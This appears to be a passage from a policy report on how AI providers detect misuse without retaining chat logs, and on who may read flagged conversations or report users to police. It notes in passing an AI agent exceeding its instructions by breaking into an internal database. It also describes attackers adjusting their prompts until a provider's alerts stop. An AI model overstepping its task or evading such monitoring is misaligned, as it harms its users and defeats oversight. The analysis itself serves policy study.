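| Status | Listed in OpenAI's documentation, for approved customers | Public beta since November 2026, for eligible customers |
| Where conversations sit | In the customer's storage, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the key | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer |
| Who runs the check | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud company's on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud |
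| What the customer receives | The full alert | A "Safety Case" without prompts or responses |
| What the AI company receives | Category and severity | Not specified |

Both systems have moved beyond the announcement stage. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists ZDR with PSP as an option, and customers who choose it must set up their own storage. The documentation also cites the technical white paper on PSP that OpenAI had promised for September. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) reported on November 25 that EFS had entered public beta, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come.

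OpenAI offers a second version, Private Retention, in which it stores the logs itself. It can require specific customers to use this version for certain models if it gives them written notice. The logs are encrypted, and OpenAI excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". OpenAI may keep only flagged content and a sample of other requests. That exposes less than a full log would, but it could also lose evidence. If neither the classifier nor the sampling picks out the thief's question about backup servers, it can't be connected to the question about the alarm.

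EFS examines a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic has not published the length of the window. Douglas wrote that anomalies are much easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour", which suggests that a window much shorter than 30 days might catch many of them. A customer that wants storage in its own cloud, customer-held keys and fully automated review has to choose each option separately.

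Anthropic sends EFS flags directly to the customer, but its announcement does not specify what signal, if any, Anthropic receives. Under its earlier ZDR agreements, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. If it still does, it would know when a single request had triggered a classifier, but not necessarily when the wider check had found a pattern.

Some customers reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies. Pogorelec reports that the cloud provider operates the safeguards there and that all the data stays within its environment. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which describes the rules before the beta, states that AWS does not share retained prompts and answers with the companies that make the models. Anthropic might therefore never learn that somebody had used its model against the hospital group.

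A campaign that targets many customers is harder to find when each customer sees only its own alerts. If a thief uses stolen keys from ten hospital groups in the same way, each group may receive one alert and treat it as a minor incident. OpenAI could at least notice ten alerts with the same category and severity. Anthropic would need a similar signal from every customer and every cloud company to do the same.

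Both companies' descriptions focus on protecting the customer's information from the provider. The employees or app users who typed the text may gain much less. If Daniel had used a legal advice app whose developer adopted EFS, the developer might have started keeping a log of his conversations, which its staff could read.

### The exception for child sexual abuse images

The promise that people learn only of an alert doesn't cover images that may show child sexual abuse. US law requires providers to report apparent material when they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. OpenAI's exception to ZDR for such images therefore continues under PSP. AWS may also store and review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports.

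Human review is useful here because a family photo of a child in the bath could trigger the classifier, and a report based on the alert alone could send the police to the parents. The exception exposes some innocent people's images, but it also protects some of those people from an accusation that no person has checked. OpenAI's staff have no similar exception that lets them open a conversation its software has flagged as a planned attack.

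### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen a key or an employee is misusing the system. The customer strongly wants to stop both, and it knows which staff are authorized to test its network. It can also recognize when an AI agent has exceeded its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database to finish a task.

Sending alerts only to the customer works badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse. Suppose a small company registers as a security consultancy and uses the model to break into other firms. If only this company receives the alerts, the attackers learn that they have been noticed. They could also change their methods one step at a time until the alerts stop. A corrupt employee who runs the alert queue at an honest company could do the same.

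Anthropic limits this risk by choosing its customers. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, organizations have to apply so that the company can confirm they are eligible, and applying does not guarantee access. A criminal group would struggle to pass as a large bank. But Anthropic has to repeat the check as the program grows, and software companies that resell access bring in users Anthropic has never vetted.

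OpenAI is better placed to deal with a dishonest customer because it receives the alert's category and severity and can decide whether to act. Its right to withdraw ZDR is less useful against a dishonest customer, because the written notice would warn them. After withdrawing ZDR, OpenAI could read only the flagged content it retained from then on and anything the customer agreed to share.

In response to misuse of Bedrock, AWS may email the customer to ask about their use of the service, and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply or who breaks the rules. These emails go to the address on the account, so a thief who controls both the account and that mailbox would answer in the customer's place.

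A stronger arrangement would send the customer a full alert and the provider a minimal one at the same time. If the customer didn't explain a severe alert within, say, 48 hours, the provider would suspend the affected key. An attacker who ignored the alert would lose access, and one who answered would have to invent an explanation without knowing what the provider had learned from other customers.

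### Appealing a false alert

The two-stage system described in earlier sections raises about 53 false alarms for every real one. At a large bank with a million conversations a day, it would raise about one false alarm a day and a real one about every 53 days. Staff could manage one alert a day, but after seven weeks of false alarms they may be inclined to dismiss the real one.

Customers also have to review the alerts themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security chiefs at regulated firms that they must now staff the alert queue. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so an analyst has to use it to find the conversations in the company's log. A bank can do this at any hour, but a company with six employees may not have anyone who can tell a network test from an attack.

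If OpenAI acts on a mistaken alert, the customer can look up the conversations, work out what happened and choose what to share in an appeal. This will be enough for many customers, but appealing will be hardest for those who most need ZDR. A security firm could show a signed contract authorizing the test without sharing any prompts. But a law firm whose documents set off the alert may be unable to show that the alert was mistaken without revealing what its client told it in confidence.

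An alert with no content is weak evidence for a severe penalty. If OpenAI suspended an account after every alert in the example, 98% of the suspensions would be mistakes. It could suspend accounts only after repeated or very severe alerts, but professional network testers trigger those too.

People whose words trigger an alert may have no way to appeal it. An employee whose chats about a divorce set off a violence alert might first learn of it from their employer's security department, and neither provider's public description mentions a way for the employee to challenge the alert with the provider.

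The provider also learns less from false alerts than it used to. In June, Anthropic gave correcting false positives as one reason for keeping logs. Because nobody at the company reads flagged conversations, it depends on customers to report mistakes, and they will probably report false alerts that interrupt their work far more often than attacks the check missed.

### Verifying what the check looks for

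Gogia considers the architecture of PSP entirely feasible and thinks the difficulty is verifying it. A customer can confirm some things for itself by inspecting its storage settings, reviewing its audit log to see when the checking software opened a file, and counting the alerts it receives. It can also plant invented attacks among its own conversations to see which ones the software catches.

Finding out what else the software looks for is much harder. A classifier is a file containing billions of numbers, and reading them would not reveal whether it also flags union organizing or criticism of a government. Attestation could prove that every customer's conversations go through the same file, which would prevent a provider from secretly giving one customer a different check. But attestation identifies the file by its hash, which doesn't show what subjects the classifier flags.

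Publishing the classifier would let researchers test it, but attackers would use it to practice evading detection. A reasonable compromise would be to give independent testers private access to the attested version. They could run thousands of harmless conversations about politics, religion and labor disputes through it and publish how many it flagged. The provider would have to invite them back after each major update, because a new version might behave differently. Such a test could reveal that a classifier was secretly trained to flag a broad subject, but it would probably miss one trained to react to a single person's name.

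### Matching known items

Verification is easier when a check compares data with a fixed list. SecureDNA, a free screening system for companies that make DNA to order, works this way. A criminal could order the pieces of a dangerous virus, so these companies need to screen each order. But customers' orders can be trade secrets, and the list of hazards is sensitive because it could guide someone trying to build a weapon.

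*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how SecureDNA keeps both secret. The maker's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece *x* into a number *H(x)*. It then disguises the number with a random exponent *r*, and SecureDNA's key servers apply a secret exponent *k* to the result:

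$$H(x) \;\rightarrow\; H(x)^{r} \;\rightarrow\; H(x)^{rk} \;\rightarrow\; H(x)^{k}$$

Finally, the maker's software removes *r* and sends *H(x)<sup>k</sup>* to a database of hazards that have gone through the same calculation. If the piece is on the list, its number matches one in the database. The key servers receive only the disguised value, and no single server holds all of *k*. The database server can't recover a harmless piece from its number without the key. The DNA maker still knows the order because it has to make the DNA, but SecureDNA does not learn what was ordered.

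The system can screen pieces as short as 30 DNA letters, and Baum and colleagues tested it on 67 million base pairs from makers in the United States, Europe and China. The list of hazards also includes altered versions that the designers predict would still work, but it can't include every possible one. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their DNA looked different. Other screening tools missed many of the redesigned sequences until developers updated the tools.

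In August 2021, Apple announced plans for a similar check on photos. iPhones would compare each photo with fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading it to iCloud. The fingerprints would come from child protection organizations, and Apple would use only those supplied by at least two organizations in different countries. The phone would attach an encrypted voucher to each photo. The encryption would prevent the phone from learning the result of the comparison, and Apple from learning it unless the number of matches reached a threshold.

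The threshold was about 30 matches. It relied on secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that a set number of them is needed to rebuild it. The phone hides the key *s* in a random polynomial:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{29}x^{29}$$

Each matching photo gives Apple one point on the curve. Thirty points determine the whole curve, including the key *s*, which unlocks small versions of the matching photos for an Apple employee to check. With 29 points, every possible value of *s* fits equally well, so Apple learns nothing about it.

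The threshold protects very well against random errors. Suppose the software wrongly matches one harmless photo in a million, and someone has 20,000 photos. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 false matches is less than one in 10⁸³. Apple promised far more cautiously that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. But errors are not always independent, because people take bursts of nearly identical pictures. Within weeks, researchers had also deliberately made harmless images with matching fingerprints, though Apple planned a second check on its servers to catch these.

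A threshold of 30 would work badly for conversations, because a thriller writer would eventually reach it and Daniel never would. A person can also describe an attack in endless ways, so the provider can't match messages against a list and has to use a model to judge what the words mean.

Apple postponed the plan a month after announcing it and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 it explained that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

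### Whether machine reading is an intrusion

Some legal thinkers argue that a search barely intrudes on anyone if it reveals only wrongdoing. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), which concerned a police dog that sniffed a car during a traffic stop. The Court reasoned that the sniff could reveal only illegal drugs, which nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing. In a *Washington Post* article the same year, Judge Richard Posner argued that sifting data by computer cannot in itself invade privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being. He added that this keeps intelligence officers from reading most private data.

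The argument is strong when the alternative is human review. In the running example, reviewers read the chats of 500 innocent people a day. If an automated check replaced those reviewers and sent out only alerts, nobody would read those chats.

But the argument depends on the check revealing only wrongdoing. Justice David Souter dissented in *Caballes* partly because drug dogs make mistakes, citing a study in which they gave false alarms 12.5% to 60% of the time. If 98% of a chatbot check's alerts were wrong, it would mostly report innocent people. And while drugs are illegal whoever carries them, whether a question about guards is dangerous depends on the person's intent.

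Another objection is that the check could later be used to look for other content. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2021), 14 computer security specialists examined plans to scan content on people's own devices. They argued that once such a system exists, a government can demand new targets, and that adding them takes little more than a new database or a software update. Users can't check whether a secret list of fingerprints has grown to include political images.

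A related technology, web filtering, has been extended beyond its original purpose. The British telecoms company BT introduced a filter called Cleanfeed in 2004 to block websites containing child abuse images. In 2011, a court ordered BT to use the same technology to block Newzbin2, a site for pirated films. The copyright holders had a legitimate complaint, but it was unrelated to child abuse.

The objection applies somewhat differently to chatbots, because a chatbot provider already has to process its users' text, while scanning a phone gives a company access to content it could not otherwise read. But a chatbot provider may find it even easier to widen the targets, since it may only need to add a sentence to a model's instructions. An open instruction to flag any other clear harm, like the one in Anthropic's monitor for computer use, sets no firm limit on what the model may report.

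### The European dispute over message scanning

The European Union has argued about machine reading since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law on child sexual abuse online. The proposal would have let authorities order messaging services to search for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Fingerprints can identify known images, but detecting new images and grooming would require a model. The orders could also have covered services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the scanning would probably have had to take place on people's phones.

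The European Parliament's 2023 position limited orders to people or groups under reasonable suspicion and excluded end-to-end encrypted services. National governments disagreed among themselves until November 2025, when they settled on a version with no compulsory scanning that would let companies continue to scan voluntarily.

The voluntary scanning has produced many false alarms. In 2024, Germany's federal police received about 205,000 reports from the US clearinghouse, which passes on what companies find. About half did not concern a crime under German law. Supporters of scanning point out that the other half did concern crimes, which investigators might otherwise never have heard about.

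A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules had allowed this scanning since 2021. In March 2026 the Parliament voted against extending it after talks with the governments failed, and it lapsed on April 3. The two sides had not agreed on the permanent law either, so the companies no longer had a clear legal basis for voluntary scanning.

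## Who may identify a user and read the conversation

A person eventually has to investigate an alert. In Daniel's case, that means reading what he wrote about the guards and perhaps finding out who user 58213 is. The reviewer can judge the text without knowing his name, so a provider can have a separate key holder look up the name without reading the text. Either role can go to someone outside the company.

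| Who decides | Speed | What they know | Reasons to look, or not to | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's safety staff | Minutes to hours | The conversation and similar accounts | Fear of missing an attack; cost; curiosity | Managers and auditors |
| Business customer | Minutes, if someone is on duty | The person and their job | Protecting itself; monitoring its staff | Employment and privacy law |
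| Court | Hours to weeks | What the applicant submits | Little personal stake | Higher courts |
| Independent body | Depends on its staffing | What the provider shows it | Depends on who pays for it | Whoever set it up |
| Several parties together | As fast as the slowest one needed | What each of them contributes | Each can refuse | Each other |

### What the companies' rules allow

By default, Anthropic does not let employees read consumer conversations. It makes exceptions when users share a chat with their feedback and when designated safety staff need to enforce the usage policy. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, a few people who work on training may also see the chats of users who agreed to that use, after software has removed the link to the account. The rule described earlier, which requires approved reviewers and a log they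 cannot alter, covers only organizations that previously had zero data retention, so it would not cover Daniel's personal account.

OpenAI lists four reasons for staff or outside contractors to read consumer content: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving its models if the user hasn't opted out. Someone may therefore read a harmless chat that no classifier flagged. OpenAI logs all such access, but its consumer rules don't offer users a copy of the log. For business data sent through the API, OpenAI's terms give engineering support, possible abuse and legal compliance as reasons for access, according to a July 2026 copy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

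Employers may also be able to read their employees' conversations. In May 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change in OpenAI's enterprise terms. The terms had previously stated that only users could view their conversations within the organization, but they now let administrators view, export and delete them. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a tool that gives business customers prompts and responses together with the user's verified email address. Employers can use either kind of access even when no conversation has been flagged, so they could use it to find out which employees are looking for another job.

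### What a log can prove

Some of Anthropic's API customers can see when its staff read their content. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feed that gives the message's identifier, the time, the department and a reason from a fixed list. The only two reasons listed for reading are a safety or policy investigation and an incident affecting the customer. Entries leave out the employee's name and can arrive up to two business days late. The feed also records when Anthropic preserves content for an investigation, which can involve re-encrypting it with a key other than the customer's own. The feed doesn't cover consumer plans or Claude's enterprise chat accounts. Google's *Access Transparency* describes similar logs for business users of Gmail and Google Docs.

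Anthropic is also testing a signed version of this log that lets customers detect whether Anthropic has removed an entry. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains the method. Software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any entry would change that final hash, so a customer who has saved an earlier final hash can demand proof that the new log still contains everything in the old one. Proving that one entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes.

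But the method can't reveal a view that was never logged. Anthropic states that its internal tools for reaching this content record every view, but customers have to trust that staff can't reach it any other way. Logs can also fail by accident. In February 2026, a missing setting stopped OpenAI's audit logs for API customers from recording events. OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in log entries and learned of the problem from a customer. These logs did not track staff access, but a log that did could fail in the same way, and its missing entries could be mistaken for a day when nobody read anything.

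Outsiders have verified much less than the companies have documented. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists several security certifications and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Such an audit can confirm that reviewers need permission to open a conversation, but the public can't learn from it how many conversations they opened or whether they had good reasons. Neither company appears to publish that information.

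### When staff misuse their access

Employees have abused access to user data at several technology companies. Google fired an engineer in 2010 for looking through teenagers' accounts. Facebook fired 52 people between January 2014 and August 2015 for misusing their access, according to *An Ugly Truth* (2021) by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang. Many were men who had looked up women they were interested in. At Ring, Amazon's home camera company, one employee watched thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms before a colleague noticed, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023. Ring couldn't determine how many others had done the same because it had not monitored who watched what.

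Other employees have used their access to user data for an outside party. US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with looking up critics of the Saudi government on its behalf. A jury convicted one of them in 2022. The other, who prosecutors said had viewed more than 6,000 accounts, had left for Saudi Arabia.

Companies can also be tempted to use their access to user data to find leakers. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained journalists' data while trying to find out who was leaking to them. In 2012 Microsoft read a blogger's Hotmail messages to find out who had leaked its software. Its terms of service allowed it to read them. When the search became public in 2014, Microsoft promised to have a former judge review the evidence before any similar search. About a week later, it promised to leave such cases to law enforcement instead.

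These are only the cases that became public, so they don't show how common abuse is. With better logs, Ring might have caught its employee much sooner. Better logs would not have prevented the Hotmail search, because the people in charge had approved it. Preventing that kind of search requires someone outside the company who can refuse it.

### Three of five key holders

A provider can give outsiders that power by splitting the key that links codes to accounts. It can use secret sharing, the technique behind Apple's threshold of 30 matching photos, but give the shares to people instead of attaching them to photos. For example, five people could each hold a share, and any three together could identify a user.

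If the key is the number 42, software picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and hides the key in a curve:

$$f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x^2$$

The five holders receive the values of the curve at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. The software then deletes the key. The first three holders can recover it together:

$$3 \times 50 - 3 \times 64 + 84 = 42$$

Any other three can do the same with different multipliers, but two can't. Real systems use far larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

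Rebuilding the key to find Daniel would be risky, because whoever had it could identify everyone else. A safer system stores an encrypted account number next to each code. Each holder applies their share of the key to Daniel's entry alone, and the combined results reveal only his account, without rebuilding the full key.

Requiring more holders to approve a request makes abuse less likely but slows access. The table below assumes that holders act independently and that each has a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour by day, a 60% chance at night, and a 5% chance of approving an improper request. These figures are invented.

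| Holders required | Enough reachable by day | Enough reachable at night | Improper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 99% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 91% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 68% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 34% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 8% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of the five holders makes abuse about 200 times less likely than requiring one, and it causes few delays by day. At night, about a third of urgent requests would fail to reach three holders within an hour. If one holder is on a long flight, the chance of reaching three of the other four is 95% by day and 48% at night, and a rule requiring all five could not be met. Paying holders to be on call at night would make the system faster without making abuse easier.

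Another solution is to act first and review afterwards. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant to intercept someone's messages normally needs a judge's approval before it takes effect. In an urgent case the interception can begin immediately, but a judge has to review the warrant by the end of the third working day after it was issued. If the judge refuses approval, the interception must stop, and the judge can order officials to destroy what they collected. A provider could similarly let two key holders act at night and have the other three review the case in the morning. This would expose most abuses quickly, though it would not prevent all of them.

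The calculation is far too optimistic if the holders influence each other. Five employees with the same boss may all say yes. If the provider appoints two holders and independent organizations appoint three, the provider needs at least one outsider to agree.

Even when the key is split, there are other ways to identify a user. The provider's login system has to identify who is using the service, so an employee with access to it might use the time of Daniel's conversation to link it to his account.

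### How US intelligence agencies reveal names

US intelligence agencies have used a similar system for years. The National Security Agency (NSA) targets foreigners outside the United States under a law known as Section 702, but some of the messages it collects come from or mention Americans. Its reports usually mask an American's identity with a phrase such as "a named U.S. person". Revealing the identity later is called unmasking.

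The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, describes the rules for requesting a name withheld from an intelligence report. Someone who has received the intelligence report can ask for the name if they need it for their work and have a permitted reason, such as needing it to understand the intelligence. Only a designated NSA official can approve the request, and only the person who asked receives the name. All 18 intelligence agencies must have procedures for documenting and approving such requests. Requests concerning an incoming president's transition team need extra approvals if they are made between the election and the inauguration.

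| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (one agency missing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,693 | 12,613 | 14,174 |
| Approved at least in part | 9,757 | 11,796 | 13,380 |
| Denied in full | 290 | 300 | 239 |

The agencies denied 1.7% of requests in 2025, down from 2.7% in 2023. Officials may be approving requests too easily, or people may ask only when they have good grounds. The totals can't show which explanation is right, but an outside review of a random sample of requests could.

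Totals can also exaggerate a change. The NSA unmasked 24,487 identities from Section 702 reports in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. ODNI attributes the increase to one report about foreign hackers' attempts to compromise critical infrastructure. The count includes companies, so many of the identities may have belonged to organizations the hackers targeted.

Some identities are never masked, because the NSA can name an American in the original report if it applies the same standards. It did so in 1,243 of 4,028 reports in 2023 and in 2,000 of 4,043 in 2025, and none of these appear in the count of unmasking requests. A provider that published only the number of requests to its key holders would likewise leave out every user whose name a reviewer had read in a chat.

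The main political criticism is that officials can use unmasking against their opponents. Good Morning America reported that Donald Trump criticized Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, for requesting names. Trump's attorney general asked John Bash, a federal prosecutor, to investigate. Bash found no evidence that senior officials had requested names for political reasons around the 2016 election. Much of the controversy concerned Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser, whose calls with the Russian ambassador leaked to the press. The *Washington Post* reported in 2020 that the FBI's document about the calls had never masked his name, so the approval process for unmasking could not have protected him.

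Civil liberties groups object more broadly that approval comes only after the government has collected the messages without an individual warrant, and that the person concerned normally never learns of it.

### How much evidence should open a conversation

One view is that nobody should read a private conversation without a warrant. The judge deciding whether to issue one would gain nothing from reading Daniel's chats and would have no product to protect. Requiring a warrant would also have stopped Microsoft from deciding on its own to read the blogger's email. In the United States, this rule would need a new law or a promise from the provider, because the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches applies to the government, not to private companies.

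A warrant requirement is hard to meet because somebody has to give the judge evidence. In the running example, a conversation still flagged after both automated stages has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. US courts don't define probable cause, the standard for a search warrant, as a percentage, but 2% would be far too low. Getting better evidence usually requires reading the conversation, which is what the warrant was supposed to authorize. The system would also produce about 509 warrant applications a day, or 186,000 a year.

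Warrants are much more practical when the government wants the data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, less than one a day, as well as 620 requests for other user data and 28 emergency requests.

The companies prefer to decide for themselves, with internal controls and outside audits. OpenAI argues that conversations with AI deserve protection like conversations with a doctor or lawyer, and it is developing features to keep them private even from its own employees. But it makes an exception for human review of the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life or a massive cyberattack. The best argument for this position is speed, since a provider can open a conversation minutes after a flag. Human review may also make abuse detection more accurate, according to Microsoft, which lets some customers of its OpenAI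 service opt out of it.

However, this arrangement depends on the quality of the audits. A provider can widen its list of permitted reasons, and an auditor who checks only whether staff followed the list would find nothing wrong. Auditors would need to read a sample of the cases and be free to publish their objections.

A compromise is to reveal more as the evidence gets stronger:

| Evidence so far | What the reviewer may see next | Who approves |
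|---|---|---|
| A high score | A summary without names | Nobody |
| A worrying summary | The flagged passage and its surroundings, with names masked | One reviewer |
| A passage that looks dangerous | The full conversation and others under the same code | A second reviewer |
| Signs of a real plan | The account behind the code | Three of five key holders |

Daniel's case might end at the second row, because the messages around his question could show that he was looking for a witness. Nobody would then need to read about his antidepressant or learn his name. Reviewers would still look at something from all 500 conversations each day. If they wrongly confirm 2% of harmless conversations, as assumed earlier, key holders would identify about ten innocent people a day.

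The extra steps also give reviewers more chances to dismiss a dangerous case. If three human decisions each advance 95% of dangerous cases, and their errors are independent, 86% pass all three. In the example, about 300 more cases a year would be missed than with a single decision. Letting reviewers skip steps when a threat is immediate would recover some of them, but each use of this rule would need a review afterwards, because anyone who wanted to abuse the system would claim an emergency.

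### Structured transparency

The most general account of this approach is *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, by Andrew Trask, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which first appeared in 2020. They argue that many disputes about privacy come from the "copy problem", which is that once you give someone a copy of information, you can't control what they do with it. Three other problems make this worse. Useful information often comes bundled with private details, as Daniel's question about the guards came with details of his medication. The person sharing information can edit it first. Whoever enforces the rules needs someone to oversee them, and that overseer needs oversight too.

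The paper proposes five capabilities that designers can combine. Input privacy means processing information without seeing it, for example in a trusted execution environment. Output privacy limits what the result reveals about the input. Input verification confirms that the information is genuine, for example that nobody has added a threat to Daniel's log. Output verification confirms that the agreed program produced the result. Flow governance controls who can change these arrangements, for example by splitting a key among several holders.

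The framework is useful because it separates what a conversation contains from what an investigator needs to know. A safety team may need to know only whether the user also asked about alarms, and software could answer that without displaying either chat. But the paper surveys possible uses without measuring how many attacks such a system would catch, and Trask, Garfinkel and colleagues accept that the copy problem itself can't be solved.

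### Notice, appeal and deletion

Suspended users usually find out when they try to log in. OpenAI lets users request a review of some penalties, including suspensions over suspected child sexual abuse material, according to its *Privacy and policies*. But if a reviewer reads Daniel's conversation and decides he is harmless, nothing happens to his account, and neither company promises in its consumer rules to tell him that someone read the conversation. In the running example, most people whose conversations reviewers open would be in his position.

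US wiretap law offers a model for notifying users after someone reads their conversations. A judge must have the people named in a wiretap order notified within 90 days after the order ends, but can postpone the notice for good cause. A provider could similarly tell users when and why someone read their conversation.

The strongest objection to telling users when a reviewer has read their conversations is that attackers could use the notices to learn what triggers a review. Someone could send slightly different questions from many accounts and see which ones reached a reviewer. A 90-day delay would make this much slower, and the provider could withhold notice during an investigation. Sending 500 notices a day would also alarm some harmless people, but a reviewer would in fact have read their conversations.

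Appeals work best if a different person decides them and the user can add context. If Daniel lost his account, he could send the court papers from his dismissal claim. The new reviewer would still need the original conversation, so the provider shouldn't delete it until the appeal deadline has passed.

If a reviewer dismisses a flag and the provider takes no action, the provider has much less reason to keep the text. Anthropic's published retention periods for flagged conversations make no exception for dismissed flags. Users can't reliably remove the text themselves, because OpenAI, for example, may keep a deleted chat for security or legal reasons. Providers can legitimately use mistaken flags to train classifiers to recognize harmless conversations. They could keep a small sample for this purpose with names and account codes removed, ideally with the user's permission.

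The provider should also correct anything it calculated from the mistaken flag. In the points system described earlier, if a reviewer cleared a user but left the points in place, the user's next harmless question could send them back to review. The provider can keep the access log, because it needs to record only that someone opened a message and why, not what the message contained.

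## When to report a user to the authorities

Once a reviewer decides that a conversation looks dangerous, the provider can ban the user, voluntarily report them to the police or another authority (a referral), or do both. The provider can lift a ban, but it can't take back a referral, because the authority that receives it decides what happens next. The question of how dangerous a user must seem before a provider makes a referral became publicly urgent in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Canada.

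### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before taking her own life, DW reported. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

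In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", and the company banned it. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided against it (Associated Press, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. Fortune (2026), citing the *Journal*, reported that about a dozen employees debated the case. Some of them wanted to call the police, according to the law firm Edelson, which criticizes OpenAI's decision in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*.

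To report a user, OpenAI's rule at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". According to Seek Your Sounds, the company also worried that police turning up at a user's home can cause distress. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that it wasn't imminent. If she had no definite plan in June, the staff correctly applied a flawed rule.

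The ban did little to reduce the danger. Van Rootselaar got around it with a second account, which OpenAI found only after the RCMP had released her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI then gave the police information about that account. The provincial government says its officials met with OpenAI the day after the shooting, in a meeting arranged beforehand, and that OpenAI didn't mention the first account. The next day, OpenAI asked for a contact at the RCMP.

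A referral in June might not have prevented the attack either. The RCMP said its officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns. They had also seized guns there about two years before the shooting and later returned them to their lawful owner. A report from OpenAI might have led them to check again for guns, or they might just have added it to a file that already contained more serious warnings.

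Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa and said afterward he was disappointed by how little the company had offered. On February 26, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, announced changes, including a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. She wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria and would refer the account to the police if the company discovered it today. Chief executive Sam Altman apologized to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". He wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report users, which would take the decision away from each company's staff.

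### How many others a lower threshold would catch

OpenAI does not appear to publish how many accounts it bans for violence, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people it would have reported to the police under a lower threshold. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five belong to people who will go on to kill. Staff seriously debate 500 of the cases, including four of those five. Suppose also that referring a future attacker to the police prevents the attack one time in four.

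| Rule | Referrals a year | Future killers referred | Referrals per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer only imminent and credible threats | 50 | 1 | 200 |
| Refer every case that staff seriously debate | 500 | 4 | 500 |
| Refer every account banned for violence | 10,000 | 5 | 8,000 |

Moving from the first rule to the second adds 600 referrals for each additional attack prevented, while moving from the second to the third adds 38,000. The second rule would have covered Van Rootselaar, since about a dozen employees debated her case. A provider could therefore have referred her without referring everyone it bans.

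But it is easy to design a reporting rule around one known killer. Any looser rule that would have flagged her looks better in hindsight, and the other people police would have visited under that rule never appear in the news.

### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic's known referrals in 2026 mostly concern threats against the company itself, but the Florida case is an exception. On September 26, a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to investigators, Anthropic's software flagged the messages and human reviewers passed them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a "diary".

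Wilkins (2026) noted in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that prosecutors charged the user with making a written threat, a second-degree felony. The court set her arraignment for November 2. Anthropic had made no public comment on the case by early October. The charge doesn't establish that she meant to attack anyone. Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them, so her lawyers could argue that she was writing to a machine, although a human reviewer did read the messages.

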